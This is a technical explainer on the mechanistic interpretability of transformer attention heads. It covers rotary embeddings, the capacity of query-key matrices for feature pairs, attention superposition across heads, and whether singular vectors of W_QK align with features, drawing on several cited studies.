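Older models such as GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding. Position is then part of the residual stream, and a head can use it in ordinary feature pairs. Rotary position embeddings work differently. They split the d_head coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the dot product, so the score is

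score = x_query^T W_Q^T R_Δ W_K x_key

where R_Δ is a rotation that depends on the distance Δ between the two positions. Instead of one bilinear form, the head has a different one for each distance, all built from the same W_Q and W_K. None of them has a rank above d_head.

Suppose a head stores a feature pair in one of these planes, with the query and key vectors pointing in the same direction. At distance Δ the pair scores cos(θΔ), where θ is the plane's rotation speed. At 1 radian per token, the score is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.42 at distance 2. A fast plane is therefore useless for detecting a pair regardless of how far apart its tokens are, but good for telling nearby positions apart. If W_Q and W_K instead turn the vectors so that they line up at distance 1, the score peaks at the previous token. Using several planes with different speeds sharpens that peak.

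A skip-bigram allows a gap of any length, so it needs planes that rotate slowly. In the original design, the speeds in a head of width 64 fall from 1 radian per token to about 0.00013 over 32 planes. Only the five slowest keep a pair's score above 0.9 up to a distance of 1,000 tokens. If two pairs share a plane, the rotation mixes them. In the fastest of these five planes, the query feature of one pair scores 0.41 in absolute value against the key feature of the other at that distance. A head can thus have far fewer usable dimensions for long gaps than its full width, although many newer models use slower rotations to support longer texts.

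Rotation also lets the key bias affect attention again. If the model adds the biases before rotating, the constant term becomes b_Q^T R_Δ b_K, which varies with distance, so it no longer cancels in softmax. A head can use it to prefer nearby positions regardless of their content. This would help with "keep … in mind", since a recent "keep" is more likely to belong to the phrase than one from several pages earlier. Kamath and colleagues note that induction needs something similar when a text mentions several names with titles, but they left the role of position to future work.

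The rewriting in *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* also covers rotation. It keeps W_QK fixed and applies a position-dependent linear map to each residual stream vector. One decomposition of W_QK then works for all distances, but the feature vectors now depend on position. The same feature therefore enters the formula as a different direction at position 10 than at position 500.

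## How many pairs a layer can hold, and why it uses several heads

So far each list of pairs has belonged to a single head, but a transformer layer has a dozen or more heads and can divide a list among them. Adler, whose random labels appeared above, asks how much width a whole layer needs for a given list, and the answer again depends on a product of two widths. He also argues that several narrow heads store more pairs than one wide head, even when each query has only one key to find, though this claim is harder to assess.

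### Pairs as edges of a graph

Adler treats the list as a directed graph. It has m items, each with its own fixed vector in the residual stream, and m′ edges. An edge from one item to another means the first, at a query position, should attend to the second, at a key position. The layer receives a context, which can be any selection of the items. For each item in the context, the layer must report all of that item's partners that are also in the context, and nothing else. Much of the paper concerns permutation graphs, in which every item has one partner and is the partner of one item, so m′ = m.

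This is easier than the counting task because each position holds a single item, so there are never ten active features at once, and because a score only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. The layer detects a pair if at least one head scores it above the threshold. The same weights work for every context because leaving some items out doesn't change the scores of the others.

The quantity to keep small is the total key width D, which is the number of heads times the head width. W_Q and W_K for the whole layer together contain 2 · d_model · D parameters, whether D = 64 means one head of width 64 or eight heads of width 8. Computing the scores also takes about the same number of operations in both cases.

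### Counting graphs

The lower bound on D comes from comparing the number of graphs with the number of possible layers. Among m items there are m(m − 1) possible edges, so the number of graphs with m′ edges is the number of ways to choose m′ of them. A layer with given weights recovers only one graph. If some setting of the weights has to exist for every graph, there must be at least as many settings as graphs. With b bits per weight, this gives roughly

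D ≥ (m′ / (2b · d_model)) · log₂(m² / m′)

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify one edge, and the bound divides by d_model because each unit of key width adds 2 · d_model weights. For 512 items and 512 edges there are about 2^5,339 graphs, so at a model width of 64 and eight bits per weight, the layer needs a total key width of at least 6. The layers that Adler trained at this size needed more than ten times that width, so the bound is a better guide to how the requirement grows than to its size.

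Real numbers have unlimited precision, so Adler gives a second proof that doesn't count bits. It assumes that the weights and item vectors have bounded size and that every score is at least a fixed margin from the threshold, which rules out solutions like the circle. A small enough change to the weights then can't change the graph. The number of weight settings far enough apart to give different graphs grows exponentially with the number of weights, which leads to the same formula.

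### A construction with one group of items per head

If the model width equals the number of items, the items' vectors can be orthogonal, and one head is enough for a permutation graph, in which each item has one partner. Each item's key is a random label of +1s and −1s, and its query is its partner's label. The right key then scores d_head, the head width, and a wrong key scores about ±√d_head. For 512 items, a head width of about 80 keeps nearly every wrong score below half the right one, although making every wrong score exactly zero would need a head width of 512.

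When there are more items than dimensions, their vectors overlap and the labels leak into one another. Adler's Algorithm 1 limits the leakage by giving each head only some of the items:

1. Divide the items into m/d_model groups of d_model items, with one head for each group. The head handles queries from its group and the partners of those items as keys.
2. Give every item a random label. Its length, which is the head width, is proportional to log m.
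3. In each head, choose the ideal queries and keys as in the single head, but only for the items in the group and their partners. All other items should have a query or key of zero.
4. Build W_Q by adding, for every item in the group, the outer product of its ideal query and its vector. Build W_K from the partners in the same way.
5. Set the threshold at half the head width.

For 512 items and a model width of 64, this gives eight heads that look after 64 items each. If w_j is the label of item j and π(i) is the partner of item i, the query that the head really computes for an item i in its group is

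W_Q x_i = w_π(i) + Σ_s≠i (x_s · x_i) w_π(s)

where the sum runs over the other items in the group. The first term is the intended label and the sum is the leakage.

How much the leakage matters depends on B, the number of items that a head serves. In a wrong pair's score, two unrelated labels agree or disagree by chance, which contributes about √d_head. Leakage in the query and leakage in the key each add about √(B/d_model) · √d_head, and the two leakages multiplied together add about (B/d_model) · √d_head. The squares of these sizes add up to (1 + B/d_model)² · d_head, while the right key scores d_head. So

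noise / signal ≈ (1 + B/d_model) / √d_head

Adler requires the model width to be at least a constant times log m to control smaller errors that do not depend on the head width.

If m items are divided into groups of B, with one head per group, there are m/B heads, and each head's width must grow as (1 + B/d_model)² to keep the noise level fixed. The product of these, the total key width, is smallest when B = d_model, which is the group size Adler uses. Smaller groups use more total width because even a head without leakage needs some width to keep its labels apart. With eight times as many items as dimensions, a single head for all the items needs about 2.5 times the total width of the best division. With 32 times as many, it needs about 8.5 times. Adler compares only growth rates, and in that comparison the ratio grows like m/d_model.

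With the best groups, the total is proportional to m log m / d_model, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The logarithm appears because the number of wrong pairs grows as m², so the noise has to shrink slightly to keep all of them below the threshold.

The construction first splits other graphs into matchings, sets of edges in which no two share a query item or a key item. If no item has more than Δ partners in either direction, Δ matchings are enough. Cutting them into pieces of at most d_model edges gives about m′/d_model + Δ heads, each with a width proportional to log m. This is efficient when the partners are fairly evenly distributed, but a single item with many partners can greatly increase the number of heads. If 1,000 items should all attend to the same key item, the construction uses 1,000 heads, even though these pairs form one complete bipartite block, which takes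 only one dimension of one head.

### What trained layers needed

To see whether training finds equally compact solutions, Adler trained layers on permutation graphs with 64 to 512 items and model widths of 16, 32 and 64. The items had fixed random vectors, so only W_Q, W_K and the threshold could change. Each context had 16 items, about half of which had their partner in the same context. For each combination of sizes, he varied the number of heads from 1 to 64 and trained every configuration ten times.

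He counted a configuration as successful if its average F1 score, which penalises both missed pairs and false ones, was at least 0.99. With about eight listed pairs per context, this allows roughly one mistake in every six contexts. Performance jumped from poor to nearly perfect within a narrow range of total widths, and the smallest successful total followed

D ≈ 1.19 · m log m / d_model

with R² = 0.944, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Three of the points had a model width of 16 and more than 64 items, which violates the assumption that d_model is large enough compared with log m. Without them, the constant is 0.966 and R² is 0.992.

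The best layers had many narrow heads. Head widths ranged from 5 to 24, with a median of 11, and the number of heads grew roughly in proportion to m/d_model. Adler also kept m/d_model at 8 while increasing the number of items to 4,096 and the model width to 512. From 512 items onwards, the required total grew about as fast as log m. Doubling the context length from 16 to 32 made little difference.

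In denser graphs, the number of edges mattered much more than the number of items. With 128 items, a model width of 32 and between 1 and 16 partners per item, the required total was about 0.46 · (m′/d_model) · log₂ m. This formula can't be right for the sparsest graphs, because it gives a total of 13 for one partner per item, while the best heads at these sizes in the main experiment were 21 wide. The counting argument gives reason to expect a smaller total per edge in dense graphs, because specifying an edge takes fewer bits when a larger share of the possible edges is present.

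The first fit gives a rough estimate of a real layer's capacity. Pythia-160M has a model width of 768 and twelve heads of width 64, so its total key width is also 768. The formula gives about 46,000 one-to-one pairs per layer with a natural logarithm and about 33,000 with a binary one. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes Adler tested. It also assumes one active feature per position and the best number of heads, which by his other fit would be between 60 and 100 instead of 12. Ten active features on each side would divide the capacity by about 100, leaving fewer pairs than the layer has key dimensions.

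### Is it the splitting that helps?

Adler's most surprising claim is that several heads are better even if each query has only one target. The usual reason for having several heads is that a query may need information from several positions at once, which never happens in a permutation graph.

His calculation for a single head holds only for designs that use random labels. In the projected sum described earlier, the noise from absent pairs depends on the number of pairs divided by the head width. Splitting both the pairs and the width among eight heads leaves this ratio unchanged, so it doesn't reduce that noise. It also makes the errors from half-present pairs worse. The larger of these errors is about 1/√d_head, which rises from 0.125 in one head of width 64 to 0.35 in a head of width 8. Taking the highest score over eight heads then gives each wrong pair eight chances to cross the threshold.

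But the noise formula stops applying once the total key width exceeds the model width. For example, Adler's single heads never reached an F1 of 0.99 with 256 items and a model width of 32. His fit gives a required total key width of 53 with a natural logarithm and 76 with a binary one. W_QK is a 32 × 32 matrix, so its rank can't exceed 32 and a single head gains nothing from any further width. Several heads can use the extra width, because picking the highest score from several matrices is not equivalent to using any one matrix. Adler doesn't make this comparison, but his results fit it. The best heads at this size were 16 wide and he only tried powers of two as head counts, so the successful layer probably had four heads and a total width of 64.

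The limit that Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard calculated for the best possible matrix supports the same conclusion. At a width of 32, it is about 110 one-to-one pairs, and Adler asked for 256. His other example of a failing single head has 512 items and a model width of 64, where the limit is about 350. The fit gives a total of 59 or 86 in that case, so it is unclear whether the rank cap alone would explain the failure. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the limit is for very large widths and requires the right key to score higher than every other key in the vocabulary, while Adler's layers only had to find it among 16 items.

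Several heads seem to have a real advantage in these small models, but leaking labels aren't needed to explain it, because one matrix is too small for the list of pairs. This reason doesn't apply to a layer like Pythia-160M's. The key widths of its twelve heads add up to the model width of 768, so a single head of that width could use all of it.

The rank cap doesn't explain all the results. With 4,096 items and a model width of 512, the fit gives a total of about 80 or 114, far below the cap, yet the best layers still had several heads. Choosing the highest of several scores may be more powerful than the noise formula suggests, or narrow heads may be easier to train. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

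#### With softmax

Adler's first model has no softmax, so he also analyses a version in which each head converts its scores into attention weights. The layer adds up the weights from all the heads, and a pair counts as detected if the sum is above ½. In the head responsible for the pair, the right key's score, after division by √d_head, is about √d_head / 2 higher than the others. A head width of about 530 is therefore required for the lead of 11.5 that gave a key 99% of the weight against 1,000 others. In general, the head width must grow as the square of a logarithm, and the total width as (m/d_model)(log m)².

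He leaves open whether the extra logarithm is necessary. It comes from using labels of +1s and −1s, which ties the size of the scores to the head width. Multiplying W_QK by a constant would increase the lead without widening the head, so a different construction may well avoid most of the extra width.

Softmax also forces a head to distribute a total weight of 1 even when it doesn't list the current query. If seven of eight heads don't list the query and the context has 16 items, every key receives about 7/16, or 0.44, from those seven heads alone, which is almost enough to cross the threshold. Adler therefore requires the context to be longer than the number of heads by some constant factor. Heads that could put their unused weight on the first token would avoid this problem.

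He estimates that using several heads still has an advantage, but that the advantage is smaller by a factor of log m. This again compares only designs based on random labels.

#### With GPT-2's embeddings

Adler's most realistic experiment uses a complete transformer layer, with softmax, an OV circuit and a small MLP. The items are 6,144 frozen token embeddings from GPT-2, and the model must learn a fixed list that gives each item a successor. Each context has 16 slots, and each slot is the sum of two item vectors. Given a query item, the model must find the slot that contains the query's successor and output the other item in that slot.

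Adler compared total key widths from 64 to 512, divided among one, two, four or eight heads, with seven runs each. With two or more heads, accuracy rose smoothly with total width, and the better divisions were nearly perfect at 512. Single heads improved between widths of 64 and 128, but from 256 upwards, many single-head runs collapsed to an accuracy near 0 and the rest stopped at about 0.81. Too many heads could also reduce accuracy when the total width was only 64, since eight heads then have a width of 8 each.

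The rank cap can't be the cause because even the largest total is below the model width of 768. The list doesn't seem too long for one head either. The noise formula predicts noise of only about 0.18 for a head of width 512 with 6,144 pairs and two items at each key, if the embeddings were random. GPT-2's embeddings are not random, and Adler expects them to interfere more. But a head of width 256 can represent everything that a head of width 128 can, so the wider heads must have collapsed because training failed.

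The task may also favour several heads for a reason unrelated to how many pairs W_QK can hold. Adler designed it so that the model never needs more than one slot, but copying the right slot raises the logits of both items in it, so the model must also suppress the successor. One head could find the slot while another attends to the query item and lowers the successor's logit.

### Relations that several heads share

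Adler's construction puts each pair in exactly one head. It could instead put every pair in every head. Each head's scores would then be noisier because it would hold the whole list, but if the errors in different heads were independent, averaging over the heads would cancel the added noise. Calculations of this kind therefore don't predict whether a trained layer puts each pair in one head or spreads it across several.

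According to the attention superposition hypothesis, a layer spreads relations across its heads, so several heads share one relation and each head takes part in several. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) point to a toy model from Anthropic in which two heads shared five relations. They also note that an earlier attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads failed for more than 90% of them. Superposition could explain that failure, but a head with one complicated function would also be hard to interpret.

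#### Two toy models

The Anthropic model had to learn skip-trigrams that share a key token but need different outputs, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head makes the error described at the start, because its OV circuit takes only "keep" as input. The researchers could work out how a simpler version with two heads solved the problem. One head attends from the query token to itself and writes the output that would be right if the shared key token were present. The other head cancels this output when that token is missing. In the example, the first head would write "mind" at every "in", and the second would remove it unless the text contained "keep".

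The researchers concluded that this was closer to building a complicated feature out of simpler ones than to superposition, in which a layer stores more relations than it has space for. The two heads perform two steps of one computation, and a layer with two heads has room for both.

In another toy model, the text contains two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, and ends with a 0. Each combination of signal tokens has a different correct output, so the model needs both to answer correctly. Training usually gave the two heads opposite orders of priority. At the final 0, the first head attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second head follows the reverse order, starting with 1 and ending with 2.

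Suppose the signal tokens are 3 and 4. The first head attends to the 3, which it does only if the text contains no 2, so it raises the outputs for 3 with 1, 3 with 3 and 3 with 4, but not 3 with 2. The second head attends to the 4, which it does only if the text contains no 1, so it raises the outputs for 4 with 2, 4 with 3 and 4 with 4. Only the output for 3 and 4 gets support from both heads. Each head's OV circuit reads a single token, but because tokens compete in the softmax, which token the head attends to also depends on which tokens are absent.

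The heads in this model had a width of 5. A single head of width 4 or more can also solve the task, apparently by storing each signal token in a separate dimension and attending to both. Two heads of width 1 can solve it too, although with so few dimensions they divide their attention in ways that are harder to describe. Splitting the task between heads is therefore not the only solution, but it can work with less total width.

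#### Sharing in trained language models

Evidence from larger models comes mostly from networks that researchers train to imitate an attention layer. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such network, called a multi-token transcoder. Each of its 100,000 features reads one direction at the key positions and writes one direction at the query position. A feature moves information between positions using a fixed weighted combination of the original heads' attention weights. Features with similar combinations often had related functions. For example, induction features relied mainly on known induction heads.

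In an 18-layer model, the network needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error when they restricted every feature to a single head. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The team presents this as preliminary work and calls the result a moderate update towards attention superposition. Some of the improvement with unrestricted features may come simply from the extra freedom each feature has to combine all the heads.

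The same team found signs of sharing between layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors, the outputs of W_V, in layers 4 and 10. One autoencoder trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. This is weaker evidence that the layers share a computation, because a feature that stays in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10 counts twice in the separate autoencoders and once in the joint one.

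#### Replacing heads with many small units

If a layer mixes its relations, one could try to replace its heads with a much larger number of simple ones. Jermyn and colleagues trained such a replacement layer with a penalty for every head of the form

(‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

Here ‖·‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The exponent β determines which relations share a head. Suppose β = ¾ and there are 64 independent skip-trigrams, each with a rank-one term of norm 1 in both matrices. The penalty is (64 · 64)^¾ = 512 if they share one head but only 64 if each has its own, so separate heads are better. An induction head that matches along 64 directions and copies along 64 also has a penalty of 512. But every direction it matches has to work with every direction it copies, so replacing it with rank-one heads would take 64 · 64 of them, with a total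 penalty of 4,096. A single head is therefore better for induction.

The replacement layer produced some heads with specific skip-trigrams and others that appeared to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and the method was hard to scale to large numbers of heads. The team suspected that the training was badly tuned and moved on to simpler experiments.

Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a method from He and colleagues, makes a similar approach work at a larger scale. It replaces the twelve heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, and the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000. Every unit has an OV circuit of rank one, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. At each position, only the 64 or 128 most active units contribute to the output. Training minimizes the difference between this output and the original layer's.

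The units don't have query-key matrices of rank one, although He and colleagues say this would be ideal. Results became much worse as they reduced the width of the queries and keys, especially below the original head width, so they kept the full width and saved parameters by having each group of 64 or 128 units share one query-key matrix. They suggest that even a single unit may need several dimensions to represent its condition for attending. Part of the loss may also come from sharing, since units that share a matrix sometimes have no clear relation to each other.

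One of their examples, a unit that performs induction only for the word "you", shows why a single relation can need several pairs. The unit attends from words such as "with", "thank" and "do" to an earlier "you" that followed the same word. Its query-key matrix therefore needs a separate pair for each of these words, such as "thank" at the query position with "you, preceded by thank" at the key position. The unit's write direction is the same for every pair.

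This unit draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M, both of them induction heads. About a quarter of all the units were spread over several of the original heads. The units were about as easy to interpret as features from a sparse autoencoder: in 24 comparisons using an automated test, they scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3. Some units only make sense together. For the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama-3.1-8B bring the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and one to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 meets all three conditions.

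*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds sharing to be much more common. Its method splits the weights themselves into small components instead of training a new layer to imitate the old one. In attention layers, these components were interpretable and usually spanned several heads. This is consistent with the figure of a quarter, because weight components and Lorsa units are different things. If either result holds in general, the same feature pair can appear in the query-key matrices of several heads, perhaps weakly in each, and a list of pairs read from one head will understate how much that pair matters to the layer.

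## Reading pairs from the weights: singular vectors

All the lists of pairs so far started from known features, but a trained head's W_QK has no labels for the features it responds to. The singular value decomposition splits W_QK into pairs of directions without needing labels, and several research groups treat these directions as the model's features. Whether the directions match the features depends on how many pairs the head detects and how the feature vectors are arranged.

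### At most d_head products

The decomposition writes W_QK as a sum of rank-one terms, which also splits the score:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T

score = Σ_k σ_k (x_query · u_k)(v_k · x_key)

The query-side directions u_k are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the key-side directions v_k. The singular values σ_k are positive, and there are at most d_head of them. Each singular vector pair contributes one term to the score, which is σ_k times the query vector's component along u_k times the key vector's component along v_k. For a head of width 64, the score is exactly the sum of at most 64 such terms, whatever the head does.

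The rows of W_Q and W_K also split the score into 64 products, but those rows are partly arbitrary. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) points out that we can multiply W_Q by A^T and W_K by A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A. This changes the queries and keys but not W_QK, so the scores and the singular vectors of W_QK stay the same.

Singular vectors are easy to read in simple cases. The head that pairs "cat" and "dog" with "sofa" and "chair" has one term, with σ = 2, u = (f_1 + f_2)/√2 and v = (f_3 + f_4)/√2, so the decomposition recovers the categories "pet" and "furniture". The seven pairs from the two overlapping blocks are harder to read. Their singular values are 2.41, 1 and 0.41, and the directions are proportional to f_1 + √2 f_2 + f_3, f_1 − f_3 and f_1 − √2 f_2 + f_3, where the last has opposite signs in u and v. The three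 products add up to the right score for every pair, but none of them corresponds to one of the seven pairs or to either block.

Singular vectors also can't reliably separate pairs of equal strength. Suppose a head detects "cat" (f_1) with "sofa" (f_3) and "dog" (f_2) with "chair" (f_4) equally strongly. Pairing f_1 with f_3 and f_2 with f_4 gives a valid singular value decomposition of its matrix, but so does pairing f_1 + f_2 with f_3 + f_4 and f_1 − f_2 with f_3 − f_4. If the feature vectors overlap slightly, the singular vectors can mix the pairs even when their strengths differ. Suppose the two query features have a dot product of 0.036, and so do the two key features. If one pair is 10% weaker than the other, the first singular vector points about 16 degrees away from the stronger pair's feature. If it is 1% weaker, the angle is about 40 degrees. In an ideal content matcher, all the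 singular values are equal, so individual singular vectors are meaningless.

### Singular vectors of a long random list

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni's construction for arbitrary lists of pairs adds one term per pair and projects the sum onto d_head random dimensions. They considered describing it by its singular value decomposition instead, but rejected this because each singular vector is a combination of many features with no short description. They write that the singular vectors of W_QK generally have little to do with the features.

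In our usual example of 1,000 pairs in a head of width 64, the query-side singular vectors align only weakly with individual features. They all lie in the random subspace, and projecting a feature onto that subspace keeps only about a twelfth of its squared length. The cosine between a feature and any direction in the subspace is therefore at most about √(1/12), or 0.29. For most combinations of a feature and a singular vector, the cosine is about 0.036, no more than for two unrelated vectors.

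A listed pair in this head still scores about 1, but the 64 products that sum to this score average only 1/64 each. Because some products are negative, a subset can reach the same total, and by a rough estimate the 25 largest are enough.

### Training features and head together

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella reach the opposite conclusion. They trained features and an attention head together in a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, based on the small reconstruction networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues.

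The head receives one query vector and several key vectors. A matrix T sets its target scores:

target score = Σ_ij T_ij · (strength of feature i in the query) · (strength of feature j in the key)

Training pushes the softmax of the head's scores towards the softmax of the target scores, while the reconstruction task keeps the features distinct. The researchers chose T and could read every feature vector, so they could check directly whether the singular vectors matched.

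Without the head, the 20 features formed ten pairs that pointed in opposite directions, one pair per dimension. The researchers then added a head with a single listed pair, feature 0 at the query position and feature 1 at the key position. After training, W_QK had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along these two features. Each of the two was also now orthogonal to every other feature, and the other 18 shared the remaining eight dimensions.

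The result held for longer lists. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 listed pairs, every listed feature lined up with a singular vector, and the singular values followed the target scores. Alignment also occurred when vectors had several active features. In the default settings, each feature is present about half the time, so a typical vector contains about ten.

In a run with four pairs, the first query-side singular vector aligned with the feature of the highest-scoring pair after about 1,500 training steps, while that feature hardly moved. The second singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then the second feature abruptly became orthogonal to the first. The remaining pairs followed in the same way. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella attribute this to two separate pressures, with the attention loss turning the singular vectors towards the features and the reconstruction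 loss making the features orthogonal.

These experiments avoid the problem of equal strengths because every pair has a different target. With four pairs, the default targets are 24, 21, 18 and 15.

The toy features can also be arranged to suit a single head, which is not possible for features in a language model. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads of width 64, so it has 768 query-side singular vectors and 768 key-side ones, all in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If each of these 1,536 vectors matched a different feature, the features could not all be orthogonal.

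### What the theorem proves

The paper's Theorem 1 covers one listed pair when the features are fixed. Let x_1 be the query feature and y_1 the key feature. Σ_X is the sum of the outer products x_i x_i^T over all the query features, and Σ_Y is the same sum for the key features. After training, W_QK has rank one, with singular vectors in the directions

u_1 ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x_1

v_1 ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹ y_1

Multiplying by Σ_X⁻¹ is a form of whitening. It shrinks the directions in which many features overlap. For example, if the query features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the whitened version of the first is (1, −0.75), which has dot product 1 with the first feature and 0 with the second. This whitened vector is a better detector than the feature itself, but its cosine with the feature is only 0.8. The singular vector equals the feature only when the features spread evenly over all directions, so that Σ_X is a multiple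 of the identity. Otherwise, multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X recovers the feature.

The formal theorem is narrow because its training target already includes the whitening. When there are more features than dimensions, usually no matrix scores exactly 1 for the listed pair and 0 for all others. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella therefore define a "teacher" head whose matrix is the whitened product, which is also the least-squares fit to those scores. They then prove that a second head trained to reproduce the teacher's attention weights must end up with the same matrix. If the attention weights are equal, the two heads' scores for each query differ only by a constant. This constant cancels when one key's score is subtracted from another's, so the difference between the matrices gives zero for every query paired with the difference between two keys. If the queries and keys are varied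 enough, the matrices must be equal.

A second theorem limits how far the singular vectors can stray when the features are spread slightly unevenly. Unevenness is measured by a number that is 0 for a perfectly even arrangement, and the bound guarantees something only if this number is below about 0.11. With the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for GPT-2's features, the measured values were between 10 and 55, so the features have at least 11 times as much squared length in the most crowded direction as in the average direction.

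They tested such values by freezing the toy model's features, stretching them along one random direction and training only the head. Even near the maximum, the average cosine between a listed feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. But in 10 dimensions, a random vector has an average cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten orthogonal directions, so this result is less impressive than it would be in 768. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X improved the match considerably. The eight listed features were exactly orthogonal before the stretching, so the experiment does not cover the random overlapping features that Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni assume.

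Alignment can also survive rotary position embeddings. In another version of the toy model, three pairs had the same target at every distance, while the target of a fourth varied with distance. All four aligned with the singular vectors of the matrix for distance 0. The head put the first three in slowly rotating planes and the fourth in the plane whose rotation speed matched its target.

### When the list is longer than the head is wide

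The overloaded toy head of width 5 described earlier, from the paper's Appendix E, comes closest to the disputed case. The researchers gave this head up to ten pairs, and the pairs with the lowest target scores shared its weakest direction. The same happened at width 10 with up to 20 pairs.

If six feature pairs share one singular vector pair equally, the head gives the same score to all 36 combinations of their query and key features, although only six are on the list. This confusion affects the pairs that matter least to the loss, so someone who reads the singular vectors would still identify most of the important pairs correctly.

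These heads never had more than two pairs per dimension, whereas 1,000 pairs in a head of width 64 is about 16 per dimension. The pairs were also unequal by design. The counting task treats every listed pair alike, so there would be no weakest pairs to push together, and the appendix does not establish what a trained head would do in that case.

### Interpretable directions in vision models

Pan and colleagues proposed reading singular vectors as pairs of features in 2024, two years before the toy model. They studied 16 vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. For each singular vector pair, they looked for the images with the largest product of a query-side and a key-side projection, and marked the patches that produced it.

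Many of the pairs made sense. In one, patches showing an animal's face attended to its eyes, nose and mouth. In others, the lower part of a car attended to its upper part and wheels, a fish in someone's hand attended to the person holding it, and the background attended to food. Several of these pairs connect different things, so a head that only matched similar content could not produce them.

Pan and colleagues also averaged the cosine between u_k and v_k, giving more weight to pairs with larger singular values. A cosine of 1 means that a direction attends to itself, as in content matching. The average was high in early layers and lower in later ones, and in some models it fell to 0 in the middle layers. The trend depended on the training objective, and several models trained without labels returned to matching similar patches in layers near the end.

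Their interpretations rely on the images with the largest products. These images show what a direction responds to most strongly, but at ordinary strengths the direction could still respond to a mix of features. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that, in a vision transformer trained with labels, most of the interaction in each head is in the few of its 64 singular vector pairs with the largest singular values.

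### Sparse decomposition in language models

If singular vectors match features, and only a few listed features are present at two positions, then a few of the 64 products should supply nearly all of the score. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Whenever a head put more than half its attention on one token, they set aside as noise the largest group of products that added up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer products remained, often only two or three, and which ones remained depended on the input.

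The later work by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella accounts for softmax, which ignores anything that raises all the scores in a row equally. They split up the relative attention instead of the score:

relative attention on j = score(query, j) − average score of the other keys

The score is linear in the key vector, so the same decomposition applies once we subtract the average of the other key vectors from x_key. Relative attention is positive whenever a key gets more than an equal share of the weight.

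The Pythia test also used the indirect-object task, with a single prompt about two people called Simon and Andrew. It covered twelve heads of Pythia-160M that earlier research had identified as part of the mechanism. At the end of training, one to four products were typically enough to reach the relative attention, fewer than at the start. Some heads needed many more, perhaps because more features play a role in them. In GPT-2, over 128 prompts, the number was also small for most heads.

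A small count is weak evidence by itself. If the 64 products were random numbers around zero with a positive sum, the three largest would typically be enough to reach that sum, because most of the others cancel. The researchers also used a measure that doesn't depend on this cancellation: (average absolute value)² / (average square). It is 1 if all 64 products have the same nonzero absolute value and 1/64 if only one is nonzero.

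This measure fell during Pythia's training. The fall disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values cannot explain it. The control is also evidence against the random projection as a model of these heads. Under that model, with 1,000 pairs and one active feature per side, we would expect a value of about 0.33, only slightly below the value of about 0.4 for random directions.

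The low count is more informative because three of the twelve heads are induction heads. An ideal matcher of width 64 would spread its score over nearly all 64 products, and three such heads would raise the average count across the twelve heads to about 15 or more. These induction heads must therefore rely on far fewer directions, at least for the names in this prompt.

In the toy model, the most important pair takes the largest singular value, but in Pythia the largest products often came from some of the smallest singular values. A small singular value can still produce a large product if the two vectors have large components along its directions, so the order of the singular values is a poor guide to what a head is doing. In the toy model, the weakest directions were the ones that several pairs shared. If the same happens in Pythia, a sparse decomposition could pick out a direction that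 mixes features.

None of these tests measured features directly. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella say that doing so was outside the scope of their paper, and they acknowledge that some singular vectors may follow directions common to many features. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, report a similar pattern in ten language models. Singular vectors tended to point towards the vectors of more informative words, such as "Newton" rather than "he", which is too broad a preference to count as a single feature. However, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that components built from singular vectors can often be described briefly in ordinary language.

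### Telling the two cases apart

The two accounts mostly describe different heads. Singular vectors should match features, or at least their whitened versions, if a head has few pairs for its width, the pairs differ in strength, and their features are nearly orthogonal. They should not match particular features if the head stores many pairs of about equal importance among features whose directions it cannot change. The results from Pythia and GPT-2 favour the first description for heads that take part in one well-studied task, which may not be typical.

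To test whether a feature pair has its own singular vectors in a given head or is part of a projected sum, we need feature directions that don't come from the head's singular vectors. A sparse autoencoder can supply them, as can the contrastive covariances of Lee and colleagues. For a feature pair known to raise the head's score, we can then compute all 64 values of σ_k (f_i · u_k)(v_k · f_j). If the pair has its own singular vectors, one value should account for nearly the whole score. In the projected sum, the values would average 1/64 of the score. This test is better than comparing cosines, because whitening can make them low even when the pair has its own singular vectors.

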